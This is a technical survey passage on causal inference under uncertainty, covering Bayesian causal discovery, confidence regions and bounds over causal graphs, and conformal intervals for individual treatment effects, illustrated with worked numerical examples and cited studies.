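The graph's arrows determine which variables to adjust for. A valid adjustment set blocks every non-causal path between the treatment X and the outcome Y. It contains no mediators and nothing that a mediator or the outcome influences. If the data include every relevant variable, the direct causes of X, called its parents, form a valid set. In a linear model, the effect of X on Y is then the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and its parents. If Y comes before X in the causal order, the effect is zero.

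Reversing one arrow in the causal graph can change the answer completely, as it did when the rows of the earlier drug table stood for fever instead of severity.

Data can rule out some graphs, because a graph implies that certain variables are independent. In the chain X → Z → Y, X and Y are correlated overall but independent among cases with the same Z. The reverse chain X ← Z ← Y and the fork X ← Z → Y imply the same independencies, so the three graphs form a Markov equivalence class. The graph X → Z ← Y differs because it makes X and Y independent overall but generally dependent among cases with the same Z. With enough data, an analyst can distinguish this graph from the other three, but can't distinguish those three from one another without further assumptions, even though X affects Y only in the chain X → Z → Y.

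### One correlation, two effects

Two variables are enough to show the problem. Suppose X and Y are Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Either of these models could have produced the data:

- X causes Y: Y = 0.6X + noise with variance 0.64.
- Y causes X: X = 0.6Y + noise with variance 0.64.

Both models give the same joint distribution, so no amount of data from it can distinguish them. But raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.6 in the first model and doesn't change Y in the second.

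An analyst who considers the models equally likely gets an average effect of 0.3, although the effect is 0 under one model and 0.6 under the other. The average is enough for someone who is indifferent to risk and has to decide now. If raising X by one unit does harm equivalent to losing 0.2 units of Y, the result is a net gain of 0.4 or a net loss of 0.2. That averages to a gain of 0.1, so this person should raise X. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) reports benefits from this kind of averaging over the two causal directions. But someone who could run an experiment first needs to know both possible effects, so the analyst should report the whole distribution.

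Stronger assumptions can distinguish the two causal directions. If the effect is nonlinear and the noise is Gaussian and additive, the two directions generally imply different distributions. The analyst then also has to defend the assumption that the noise has that form.

### A probability for every graph

Bayesian causal discovery assigns each graph G a posterior probability given the data D:

P(G | D) ∝ P(G) · P(D | G).

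P(G) is the prior probability of the graph. P(D | G), the marginal likelihood, averages the graph's fit to the data over all the arrow strengths that the prior on those strengths allows, so it penalises arrows that barely improve the fit. If two graphs have the same marginal likelihood, the data don't change their relative probabilities.

*SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) shows how much the prior matters, using 1,000 cases from a linear Gaussian model in which one variable causes another. A prior that strongly favoured the wrong direction led to a posterior probability of 84.7% for that direction, and one that strongly favoured the correct direction led to 83.2% for it. In a nonlinear version, where data can settle the direction, the correct prior led to 95.2% for the true graph. The wrong prior led to 86.4% for a graph with no arrow, so a strong prior can produce a confident error even when the data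 can identify the graph.

Computing the posterior becomes the main obstacle as the number of variables grows. Two variables allow 3 graphs, three allow 25, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. *DiBS* (Lorch, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2021) reports that exact calculation is feasible only up to about 20 variables. Older approximate methods move from graph to graph by changing one arrow at a time, and can take a very long time to get from one group of plausible graphs to another.

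DiBS replaces this search with gradient-based optimisation:

1. Give each variable i two lists of numbers, uᵢ for its role as a cause and vᵢ for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from i to j is σ(α uᵢ·vⱼ), where σ converts any number into a probability and α controls how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1.
2. Create several random versions of these lists, called particles.
3. Repeatedly move each particle toward a higher posterior probability and away from nearby particles, with a penalty for cycles.
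4. Increase α and the penalty until each particle represents a single graph, and discard any graph that still has a cycle.

The repulsion between particles is meant to keep them from settling on the same graph. Lorch and colleagues tested the method on 30 random networks with 20 variables and only 100 observations each. When the method inferred arrow strengths along with the graph, a version that weights each particle by its posterior probability was the only method to do well on every measure. However, each posterior consisted of only 30 graphs, and an equivalence class can contain far more.

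Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, construct each graph from scratch instead. A neural network starts with no arrows and repeatedly chooses whether to add one or stop, and a filter excludes any arrow that would create a cycle. The reward for a graph is R(G) = P(G) · P(D | G). Training tries to satisfy the following condition whenever adding one arrow turns G into G′:

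R(G′) · P_B(G | G′) · P(stop | G) = R(G) · P(G′ | G) · P(stop | G′).

P_B is the fixed probability that a given arrow was the last one added. If the condition holds everywhere, the network generates each graph with probability proportional to its reward, and these probabilities form the posterior. Suppose there are two variables, and the reward is 1 for the empty graph and 4 for each of the two graphs with one arrow. The network should then stop immediately with probability 1/9 and add each arrow with probability 4/9. For X → Y, both sides of the condition equal 4/9.

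Each graph the method samples is acyclic and independent of the previous one. Deleu and colleagues report that it closely matched the exact posterior on small graphs. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extended the method to infer arrow strengths as well. Other researchers train one network in advance on many simulated graphs, an approach that a later section covers.

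Each sampled graph gives an adjustment set and an effect, and the effects together form a distribution. An analyst can also use the samples to judge how risky a particular adjustment is. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) adds up the probabilities of all graphs in which a given set is valid. If a variable is a confounder in graphs with a total probability of 60% and a mediator in the rest, adjusting for it has a 60% probability of being valid. Checking one set this way is quick, but searching all sets for the best one becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows.

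### Graphs that the approximation leaves out

Many papers summarise a posterior by listing a probability for each arrow, which loses information about how the arrows depend on one another. Suppose the three equivalent graphs from earlier, X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y, each have a probability of 1/3. The arrow X → Z then has a probability of 1/3 and Z → Y has 2/3. Treating the arrows as independent gives a probability of 2/9 that X affects Y through Z, but the correct figure is 1/3. It also gives a probability of 1/9 to X → Z ← Y, which the data have ruled out. *Causal Discovery on Higher-Order Interactions* (2025) notes that the ban on cycles is enough by itself to make arrows dependent on one another.

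Zinage's method models these dependencies with normalizing flows. In a test on linear networks with 10 variables and 10 arrows, it still gave nonzero probability to an average of only 6% of the graphs in the true equivalence class. Without the flows, the average was zero.

A likely reason is that many such methods minimise an objective that heavily penalises giving probability to implausible graphs but barely penalises leaving out plausible ones. If two graphs each have a true probability of 50%, ignoring one of them adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the objective, however much data there is. Zinage added repulsion between particles, as in DiBS, to counter this, but removing it changed the coverage of the equivalence class only from 6% to 5%, well within the margin of error. An analyst who uses such a posterior might confidently report a single effect because the samples never included the equivalent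 graphs that imply other effects.

The formula for scoring graphs can also create false confidence. In *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation*, Nazari, Arashi and Sadeghkhani (2026) tested whether their own score gives equivalent graphs the same value. It favoured one member in all 174 equivalence classes they examined. The median gap between the best and worst member was 8.4 on the log scale, a factor of more than 4,000. The data don't justify this preference, as they acknowledge. An older score, BGe, gives equivalent graphs the same value, but it found fewer of the true arrows in their simulations.

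### Are the edge probabilities calibrated?

Edge probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the edges given a probability of 80% exist. Few tests have measured this directly. *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2024) explains that researchers rely on substitute measures when they can't compute the true posterior. One is the expected structural Hamming distance, the average number of edge changes needed to turn a sampled graph into the true one.

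This measure can't detect overconfidence in the two-variable example. If a reversal counts as one change, a posterior split evenly between the two directions has an expected distance of 0.5. A method that picks a direction at random and gives it 100% probability has a distance of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so it also averages 0.5. The Brier score does distinguish them. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability and the truth (1 if the arrow exists, 0 if not), so lower is better. The even split scores 0.25, and the random guess averages 0.5.

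Nazari and colleagues checked calibration on 12 simulated networks with 25 variables each, which have 7,200 possible arrows in total:

| Stated probability | Possible arrows | Mean stated probability | Share that existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 7,046 | 0.00 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30 | 0.28 | 7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 11 | 0.46 | 9% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Above 0.8 | 109 | 0.99 | 94% |

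They conclude that users can trust probabilities near 0 and 1 but should be cautious about those in between. The figures don't justify that much trust. In the top row, 1.8% of 7,046 is about 127 real arrows, whereas a mean probability that rounds to 0.00 implies at most 35. The bottom row has only about 102 real arrows, so more than half of the real arrows had a stated probability close to zero. This is a serious problem for choosing an adjustment set, since a missed arrow may be the one from a confounder to the treatment.

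The simulations may also have made directions too easy to find. In a related test, every true connection that the BGe score recovered had the correct direction. BGe gives equivalent graphs the same score, so it can't determine the direction of an arrow that points different ways in those graphs. Something else in the simulation, such as the order of the variables, may have supplied the directions.

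Results on real measurements are worse. The standard benchmark, from Karen Sachs and colleagues, has 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in human immune cells, along with a consensus graph of 18 arrows. Zinage compared six Bayesian methods on it, including DiBS, and their Brier scores ranged from 0.153 to 0.185. If the score averages over all 110 possible arrows, giving each one a probability of 18/110, or 0.16, would score 0.137, which is better than all six methods. The consensus graph may itself be incomplete, so some of the error could come from the graph.

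On simulated nonlinear networks with 20 variables and 40 arrows, Zinage's method scored 0.077 and the equivalent constant rule scored 0.094 (lower is better). Without its prior, which favoured graphs with few arrows, the method scored 0.208. With only 300 observations for 380 possible arrows, most of the method's calibration came from the prior.

### Confidence regions that include the graph

A confidence region needs no prior over graphs. *Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models* (Strieder and Drton, 2023) constructs one that covers uncertainty about both the graph and the size of the effect. It assumes linear effects, no hidden confounding, and Gaussian noise with the same variance for every variable. Under these assumptions, unlimited data would determine the graph.

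The method tests each possible effect size ψ and keeps those that the data don't reject:

1. For every causal order of the variables, find the best fit to the data, and drop orders that fit much worse than the best one.
2. For each remaining order, find the best fit in which the effect is exactly ψ.
3. Keep ψ if at least one order fits almost as well as the best model overall.

It is enough to consider orders of the variables, because any acyclic graph is a special case of a graph with every arrow that some order allows. Twelve variables allow more than 10²⁶ graphs but only about 479 million orders, and the method can reject many of these orders after checking their first few variables.

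In the two-variable example, both causal orders fit the data equally well. With 1,000 cases, the 95% region consists of the interval from 0.53 to 0.67 and the single value 0, and it excludes values between them, such as 0.3. This shows that the size of the effect is fairly certain if X causes Y, but the direction is unknown.

Strieder and Drton compared the method with bootstrapping, which learns a new graph and effect from each of many resampled datasets. In simulations with six variables and weak effects, the 95% bootstrap intervals contained a non-zero true effect as little as 70% of the time with 100 cases and 76% with 1,000. The method's regions contained it at least 98% of the time in every setting. Bootstrapping reached 95% when the effects were strong, because the graph was easier to learn.

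On ten proteins from the Sachs data, measured in 853 cells, the method's regions contained 84 of the 90 effects between pairs of proteins, compared with 66 and 72 for two bootstrap methods. The reference effects came from regressions based on the consensus graph, not from experiments, so these counts measure agreement with that graph more than accuracy. Of the 90 regions, 67 included both zero and non-zero values, so even under strict assumptions, the data usually weren't enough to tell whether one protein affected the other.

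The assumption of equal noise is very strong, and it depends on the units of measurement. Suppose X has a variance of 1 and Y = 0.75X + noise with variance 1, which again gives a correlation of 0.6. The total noise variance is 2 if X comes first and 2.20 if Y does, so 50 cases would typically be enough to reject the wrong order. If X is recorded in units half as large, its values double and the totals become 5 and 4.12. Putting Y first now gives the smaller total, so the method favours the wrong direction even though the causal relationship is the same. Strieder and Drton found that coverage held up under small departures from equal variances, and they recommend the assumption for variables of a similar kind measured by similar techniques. The assumption would be hard to justify for a mixture of age, blood pressure and income.

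### Bounds over all plausible graphs

Padh and colleagues estimate a range for the effect without using a prior or assuming equal variances. The analyst sorts possible arrows into known to exist, known to be absent, and unknown. The method then looks for the lowest and highest effect among all acyclic graphs that fit this knowledge. If only a few arrows are unknown, a computer can try every graph. Otherwise, the method gives each unknown arrow an adjustable number and uses these numbers to sample a graph. It then finds a valid adjustment set, estimates the effect by regression, and adjusts the numbers to push the effect down or up.

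For two variables whose causal direction is unknown, the bounds are 0 and 0.6. The method reports only these two ends, so the range includes every value between them, such as 0.3. It doesn't weight graphs by how well they fit the data, so an implausible graph can set a bound unless the analyst excludes it.

In simulated linear networks, the bounds from the method's two versions contained the true effect in 97% and 100% of runs. They were on average about two and a half times as wide as the exact bounds, partly because Padh and colleagues widen them to allow for sampling error. The search can stop before it finds the most extreme graph, and one version's bounds covered only 93% of the exact range on average.

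Padh and colleagues then used the IHDP benchmark as if they knew nothing about its graph. They ran the PC algorithm, which learns arrows from independence tests, on ten different orderings of the variables. They treated arrows that appeared in every run as certain and those that never appeared as impossible. The resulting bounds were 2.4 and 7.2, which contain the true effect of 4.7, but each bound varied by about 2 between resampled datasets. IHDP's characteristics date from before the treatment, so a real analyst could have ruled out any arrow from the treatment to them, which might have made the bounds much narrower.

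The independence tests are a more serious weakness, because they often miss real connections in small samples. When the true correlation is 0.1, a standard test at the 5% level detects it about 17% of the time with 100 cases and about 89% of the time with 1,000. Reordering the variables doesn't solve this, since every run uses the same data. If the tests miss a weak confounder in all ten runs, the procedure classes its arrow as impossible, and the bounds can exclude the true effect. Treating an arrow as unknown whenever the tests fail to find it would be safer but would widen the bounds.

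Most of these methods also assume that no hidden variable influences two recorded ones. Padh and colleagues call this a limitation, since there is "virtually always confounding" in practice. In the two-variable example, suppose a hidden factor H with variance 1 influences both variables, with X = 0.9H + noise and Y = −0.2X + 0.89H + noise. The correlation can still be 0.6, but raising X by one unit lowers Y by 0.2. This effect lies outside the bounds of 0 to 0.6, the confidence region, and any posterior that covers only the two directions. An analyst who suspects such a factor needs the sensitivity analysis or the wider bounds of the previous sections, even after accounting for every possible arrow between the recorded variables.

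## Can an interval for one person's effect be guaranteed?

The methods described so far mostly estimate average effects. A patient considering a drug wants to know what it would do to them, but even a perfect trial can leave that almost completely unknown.

Suppose a randomised trial of unlimited size finds that 60% of patients recover with a drug and 40% recover without it. Let h be the share of patients whom the drug harms, meaning that they would recover only without it. The average effect, 0.20, is the share cured minus the share harmed, so the drug must cure a share of h + 0.20. Another 0.40 − h would recover either way, and the same share wouldn't recover either way. None of these shares can be negative, so the drug may harm anywhere from 0 to 40% of patients.

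| | Least possible harm | Y(1) and Y(0) independent | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured by the drug | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Harmed by the drug | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Recover either way | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Don't recover either way | 40% | 24% | 0% |

All three columns produce the same trial results, because a trial doesn't determine the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0), which describes how a person's two outcomes are related.

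Now suppose we want a set of effects that includes the true effect for at least 90% of patients. The set must contain 0 and 1 in the case with the least possible harm, and −1 and 1 in the case with the most. To meet the 90% requirement in both cases, it must contain −1, 0 and 1, which is every possible effect.

For a measured outcome such as blood pressure, a more useful interval is possible, but its correct width depends on the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0). Suppose that, among patients with the same x, each outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. If the two are also jointly normal with correlation ρ, the individual effects have a standard deviation of 10 · √(2 − 2ρ) mmHg. A 90% interval then extends 23 mmHg either side of the CATE if the outcomes are independent (ρ = 0), 33 mmHg if ρ = −1, and 0 mmHg if ρ = 1.

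### Turning past errors into an interval

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, puts an interval around any model's predictions without assuming that the model is right. Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation*, describe the most common version:

1. Train a model on part of the data.
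2. Measure the size of its errors on people held out from training.
3. Find the error size that about 90% of the held-out people don't exceed.
4. Add and subtract that number from the prediction for a new person.

With 99 held-out patients, a 90% interval uses the 90th smallest error. If that error is 12 mmHg, every new prediction gets an interval of plus or minus 12 mmHg. The new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among the combined errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This requires the new and held-out patients to be exchangeable, which they are if they are all drawn at random from the same population. The intervals are then valid even if the model predicts poorly, but larger errors make them wider.

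A popular variant, conformalized quantile regression, trains the model to predict a low and a high percentile of the outcome instead of a single value. The held-out errors then measure how far outcomes fall outside that range, and the intervals can be wider for patients whose outcomes vary more.

None of this works directly for individual effects. Step 2 compares predictions with recorded values, and nobody's effect is on record.

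### Correcting for who gets treated

Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès adapted the method in 2021 by predicting one potential outcome at a time. To predict how untreated patients would have fared with a drug, they train a model on treated patients and measure its errors on other treated patients. Treated and untreated patients usually differ, so they weight the errors. *Conformal Inference of Individual Treatment Effects Using Conditional Density Estimates* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) gives the weight for a treated patient with characteristics x as (1 − e(x))/e(x), up to a constant, where e(x) is the probability that a patient with those characteristics is treated.

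In the earlier drug study, doctors treated 75% of mild cases and 25% of severe ones. If the hospital records severity, a treated mild case gets a weight of 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, and a treated severe case gets 3. The treated group has three mild cases for every severe one, so after weighting, its ratio of mild to severe is 1 to 3, the same as in the untreated group.

The interval then uses the weighted 90th percentile of the errors. The new patient's weight is also included, with an infinite error because their actual error is unknown. If this weight is more than 10% of the total, the interval is infinite. Suppose doctors give the drug to only 1% of patients like the new one, so the new patient's weight is 99, and 200 held-out patients have an average weight of 1. The new patient then has a third of the total weight, and the method correctly gives an infinite interval.

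The guarantee depends on how much the analyst knows about how treatment was assigned. In a randomised trial, where the propensity scores are known, the interval contains the missing outcome with at least the stated probability, for any sample size and any distribution of outcomes. In an observational study, the analyst has to assume consistency, overlap and no hidden confounding, and estimate the weights. Coverage is then approximately right if the analyst accurately estimates either the propensity scores or the outcome percentiles.

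Wang and Qiao state how much coverage bad weights can cost. If α is the allowed miss rate, ŵ the estimated weights, and w the true weights scaled to average 1, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ · E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

If the weights are off by 0.2 on average, a 90% interval may cover only 80% of outcomes. An analyst can't calculate this loss of coverage because it depends on the true weights, which are unknown.

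### From one outcome to the effect

For people in the study, one of the two outcomes is known, so an interval for the other gives an interval for the effect. If a treated patient's blood pressure is 130 and the interval for their untreated blood pressure is 128 to 150, the interval for the effect is −20 to 2.

A new patient has no recorded outcome, so both Y(1) and Y(0) need an interval. The simplest solution, called a Bonferroni interval, combines 95% intervals for Y(1) and Y(0). The lower limit for the effect is the lowest Y(1) minus the highest Y(0), and the upper limit is the highest Y(1) minus the lowest Y(0). Each interval misses at most 5% of the time, so the combined interval misses at most 10% of the time, whatever the joint distribution is. In the blood pressure example, it extends 39 mmHg on either side of the CATE. It would cover 95% of effects if the correlation between the two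 outcomes were −1, and more than 99% if they were independent.

Lei and Candès also proposed nested methods, which start with the intervals for people in the study. The inexact version trains a model to predict the ends of those intervals from x and applies it to new patients. According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, Lei and Candès found that its intervals were often much narrower than those from their other versions, with similar coverage. The exact version adds another conformal step to restore the guarantee.

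*Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which the inexact version fails at every sample size. The two outcomes are independent of each other and of x, and each has a standard deviation of 1. For someone in the study, only one outcome is uncertain, so a 90% interval extends 1.645 on either side of its centre. A new patient gets an interval of the same width, but both of their outcomes are uncertain, so the interval covers only 75.5% of effects.

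Ahmed Alaa, Zaid Ahmad and Mark van der Laan proposed another approach, conformal meta-learners, in 2023. It replaces each held-out person's unseen effect with a stand-in calculated from the records and applies ordinary conformal prediction to the stand-ins. One version, called doubly robust, uses

predicted effect + (T − e(x)) / (e(x) · (1 − e(x))) · (recorded outcome − predicted outcome).

If half the patients take the drug and a treated patient's outcome is 3 points above the prediction, the stand-in for that patient's effect is 6 points above the predicted effect. The stand-ins are noisier than the real effects, which is supposed to make the intervals wide enough.

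Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects*, show that if the underlying models are correct, the stand-ins have at least as much variance as the real effects. But a larger variance doesn't ensure a larger 90th percentile. Suppose a trial gives the drug to 10% of patients and we know all the averages exactly. Each patient's outcomes with and without the drug have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −1. The real effects then have a variance of 4 and the stand-ins have a variance of 11. Most of the stand-ins' variance comes from the few treated patients, so the 90th percentile of the absolute errors is only about 2.5. An interval of plus or minus 2.5 covers about 80% of the real effects.

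Alaa and colleagues proved that their intervals are valid at confidence levels above some threshold, which depends on the unknown distribution. Delbianco and Tohmé accept that the levels people use in practice are above this threshold, but Tao and colleagues argue that the threshold can be arbitrarily close to 100%. The example of a trial with 10% of participants treated supports Tao and colleagues.

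Tao and colleagues also propose Split-Pair, which randomly pairs the errors of treated and untreated held-out people and uses the differences to set the interval's width. It assumes that Y(1) and Y(0) are independent among people with the same x, and that the noise has the same distribution for every x. They compared the methods on simulated data from 1,000 people, with a noise standard deviation of 1 and treatment probabilities between 25% and 50%. The table shows the actual coverage of nominal 90% intervals for new people, by the correlation between the noise in the two outcomes.

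| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.5 | Correlation −1 | Average width at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 99.6% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 9.3 |
| Exact nested | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 9.8 |
| Inexact nested | 87.3% | 79.4% | 73.8% | 4.8 |
| Doubly robust meta-learner | 91.9% | 85.5% | 79.6% | 5.5 |
| Split-Pair | 89.2% | 83.8% | 76.9% | 5.2 |

With a correlation of 0, someone who knew the true distributions could use an interval 4.7 wide. The two methods whose coverage stayed above 90% in every column gave intervals about twice as wide. The methods with narrower intervals did well only when the correlation was favourable, and a user can't tell from the data whether it is.

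Background knowledge may suggest whether the correlation between a person's outcomes with and without treatment is positive or negative. Patients who do well without a drug often also do well with it. If that remains true among people with the same x, the correlation is positive and intervals based on independence are too wide. The correlation could be negative if a drug helps some patients by a mechanism that harms others. Models that predict both outcomes jointly, including the pretrained ones in the next section, also need an assumption about this correlation.

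Memmesheimer and colleagues selected 11 papers from about 1,250 search results and found that overly wide intervals were a recurring problem. They didn't pool coverage or width across the papers, which mostly used simulated data. Nine of the 11 methods assume no hidden confounding. Wang and Qiao narrow the intervals for each outcome by keeping only values with a high estimated probability density, but this can't remove the width that comes from not knowing the joint distribution of the outcomes.

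### The impossibility theorem

For observational data, Tao and colleagues prove that a guarantee without further assumptions is useless. Their theorem covers any method that uses only the recorded data, the new person's x and perhaps some random numbers. Suppose that the method's 90% intervals contain the new person's effect at least 90% of the time for every distribution with no hidden confounding and strict overlap, where the minimum propensity score may differ between distributions. Suppose also that at least one recorded characteristic is continuous, such as weight. Then the interval must contain any number chosen in advance, whether zero, a million or minus a million, at least 90% of the time.

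The proof has three steps:

1. **Remove overlap.** Take any distribution without overlap and replace a tiny fraction of the treatment decisions with coin tosses. The new distribution has overlap, but the data look almost the same. Intervals that are valid with overlap must therefore also be valid without it.
2. **Allow hidden confounding.** Divide the range of the continuous characteristic into a huge number of equally likely cells, and let the cell and x together determine who gets treated. There is no hidden confounding, because treatment depends only on recorded characteristics. But if everyone is in a different cell, nobody can distinguish this pattern from treatment that depends on a hidden factor. With a billion cells, the chance that any two of 1,001 people share one is at most 0.05%. The intervals must therefore also be valid under hidden confounding.
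3. **Fill in the missing outcomes.** Under unlimited hidden confounding, the missing outcomes can be anything. Choose them so that everyone's effect is exactly a million. The recorded data don't change, so neither does the interval, which must contain a million at least 90% of the time.

The theorem also applies to a guarantee that holds only as the sample grows, if that guarantee must hold uniformly over all these distributions. Intervals that satisfy such a guarantee must become infinitely long on average.

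Tao and colleagues also prove that the average length is infinite when no characteristic is continuous, or when there are no characteristics at all. This result matters much less in practice. Even if doctors treat half of all patients at random, a sample of 100 has a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰ of containing no treated patients. A valid interval has to be infinite for such a sample, so its average length is infinite even if it is short in nearly every other sample. With no recorded characteristics and no hidden confounding, ordinary conformal prediction within each treatment group gives valid, finite intervals once both groups are large enough. The practical problem comes from continuous characteristics, which let treatment depend on x in patterns too fine for any sample to detect.

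To test such a pattern, Tao and colleagues divided the range of two characteristics into a checkerboard of 100 squares. The chance of treatment alternated between 95% and 5% from square to square, so overlap held, and there was no hidden confounding. Outcomes were ten times noisier under whichever treatment was rare in a square. With 1,000 people, each square held about ten, and usually one or none of them received the rare treatment. With a 90% target, coverage ranged from 23% for the inexact nested method to 89% for the exact nested method, whose intervals were 37 wide. The Bonferroni intervals covered 55% to 58% of effects.

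This test was deliberately adversarial, and doctors rarely treat patients in a checkerboard pattern. A much larger sample would reveal the pattern, but a finer pattern could go undetected even in that sample. The theorem shows that the validity of intervals from observational data depends on an assumption that treatment or outcomes vary with x in a way the analyst can learn. It doesn't show that these intervals are usually wrong.

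Lei and Candès's guarantees for randomised trials still hold, because the theorem doesn't apply directly to methods that use known propensity scores. Their approximate guarantee for observational data also holds, because it requires accurate estimates of the propensity score or the outcome percentiles. Split-Pair still reaches the right coverage in large samples if its assumptions are true. Intervals can't be infinite when outcomes have known limits, but as the 60% and 40% example shows, a finite interval can still include every possible effect.

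### Allowing for hidden confounding

Ying Jin, Zhimei Ren and Emmanuel Candès (2023) combined conformal prediction with the assumed limit Λ on how strongly a hidden factor may shift the odds of treatment. Each held-out person has a range of possible weights instead of a single one. In the drug study, the weight of 3 for a treated severe case becomes a range from 1.5 to 6 when Λ = 2. The method uses the least favourable weights in these ranges, which make large errors count more and small ones count less.

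Suppose a coin toss appears to have decided the treatment, but Λ = 2. Errors above any given size can then be at most twice as common among the untreated as among the held-out treated patients. Using the 95th percentile of the errors instead of the 90th is enough to miss no more than 10% of the outcomes. If errors follow a bell curve, this widens the interval by about a fifth.

Memmesheimer and colleagues report that the guarantee is exact when the propensity score is known and approximate when the analyst estimates it. The true weights have to lie between the estimated limits, so the guarantee fails if Λ is too small. The limits don't have to be close to the true weights. Yin and colleagues (2024) also extended conformal intervals for individual effects to hidden confounding. Zonghao Chen and colleagues (2024) avoid choosing Λ by estimating the weights with some data from a randomised trial,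 so their method can help only where such data exist.

Sometimes the study limits how different the groups can be. In a trial of job training, the programme may affect who finds work, and only people with jobs have wages to record. *Conformalized Lee Inference* (Lee, 2026) assumes that the programme never prevents anyone from having a recorded wage. Comparing the share of people with recorded wages in each arm then gives the proportion of treated workers who would have had one without the programme. If that proportion is 90%, the method uses the 91st percentile of the errors instead of the 90th. Lee applied the method to the National Job Corps Study, a randomised trial of access to a training programme. Most of the individual intervals included both wage gains and wage losses, so even with random assignment they seldom showed whether the programme had raised a particular person's wage.

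### Coverage for people like this one

All these guarantees are averages over patients. If an interval covers 95% of effects for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest, its average coverage is 90%, even though it misses more than half of the effects in the smaller group. Earlier theorems by Vovk and by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues show that guaranteeing coverage for every patient is impossible in general. If the characteristics x are continuous and the guarantee has to hold for every distribution, no method can guarantee coverage at every x with intervals of finite average length, even for ordinary predictions.

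Delbianco and Tohmé aim for something in between, coverage for people similar to the patient. Their method gives held-out people more weight the closer they are to the patient, based mainly on the characteristics that are important for the treatment effect in a causal forest, which estimates CATEs from many decision trees. The interval for each potential outcome has exact coverage for a person drawn at random from this weighted neighbourhood, without a propensity model, provided there is no hidden confounding. Coverage for the patient can be lower by up to a localisation error, which measures how much the distribution of prediction errors differs between the neighbours and the patient.

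A smaller neighbourhood reduces that error but contains fewer people. If neighbours are weighted by similarity, with an identical person counting as 1, the weights of the held-out neighbours who received a given treatment must total at least 9 to give a finite 90% interval for the outcome under that treatment. An interval for a new patient's effect requires two 95% intervals, one for each treatment, so the weights in each treatment group must total at least 19.

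Delbianco and Tohmé ran simulations with 4,000 people and 20 characteristics, only three of which mattered. They compared average coverage with coverage in the worst of 50 overlapping groups. Each group contained a tenth of the population, such as the people with the highest propensity scores. All intervals had a nominal level of 90%.

| Method, for new people | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Average width |
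|---|---|---|---|
| Causal forest interval for the CATE | 22% | 13% | 2.0 |
| Nested method of Lei and Candès | 87% | 58% | 11.3 |
| Doubly robust meta-learner | 95% | 62% | 15.7 |
| Bonferroni without weights | 98% | 87% | 18.6 |
| Localised | 99% | 98% | 18.2 |

The causal forest's intervals are meant for the CATE, so the 22% isn't a defect of the forest. But someone who read them as intervals for individual effects would be badly misled. The meta-learner's result shows that coverage can be good on average even when more than a third of the intervals in one group are wrong.

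Localisation nearly eliminated that problem, but 4.7% of its intervals were infinite, and the width in the table excludes those. The finite ones were also much wider than necessary. Someone who knew the true distributions could have used intervals 5.7 wide for half the population and 10.9 wide for the other half. Much of the localised method's coverage came from combining two 95% intervals, which is conservative. For people in the study, who need only one interval, its coverage was 89% on average and 71% in the worst group. That was still better than the 35% without weights and the 65% with the weights of Lei and Candès. Part of the remaining shortfall arose because the neighbourhoods were too wide to capture an abrupt change in how much effects varied.

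The IHDP benchmark had only about 70 treated children available at a time for measuring errors, so the method had to use such wide neighbourhoods that it was almost the same as the unweighted one. Both methods covered about 98% of effects, with intervals of nearly equal width. Delbianco and Tohmé recommend reporting the effective number of comparable people next to each interval, and treating an infinite interval as a sign that one treatment group has too few comparable people.

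## Can Bayesian and pretrained causal models be trusted about their own uncertainty?

Conformal methods measure a model's errors on held-out people. A Bayesian causal model instead computes its uncertainty from a prior and the data, so its intervals can be wrong if either the prior or the computation is poor. Earlier examples showed that more data may never correct a prior about hidden confounding. Priors can also cause serious errors even when the data include every confounder.

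### Why a neutral prior can expect little confounding

A Bayesian estimate of the ATE usually starts with a prior over two functions, μ₀(x) and μ₁(x), which give the mean outcome without and with the treatment. Analysts often use Gaussian processes or the tree-based method BART as the prior. Each draw from the posterior is a plausible pair of functions, and averaging μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) over the patients gives one plausible ATE. Repeating this for many draws gives a distribution of ATEs called the plug-in posterior.

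Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* that priors of this kind rarely generate datasets with strong confounding. Suppose a hospital records p independent characteristics of each patient. One weighted sum of them influences the choice of treatment, another influences recovery, and the bias in a raw comparison of treated and untreated patients is proportional to the correlation between the two sums. If a prior draws the two sets of weights independently and favours no direction, the correlation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√p. With 100 characteristics, the prior assigns about 95% probability to a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2.

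The analyst may not have intended to claim that confounding is weak, but the claim follows from being neutral about each characteristic separately. It is also a poor description of medicine, where doctors often choose a treatment based on how they expect the patient to fare, which makes the correlation strong.

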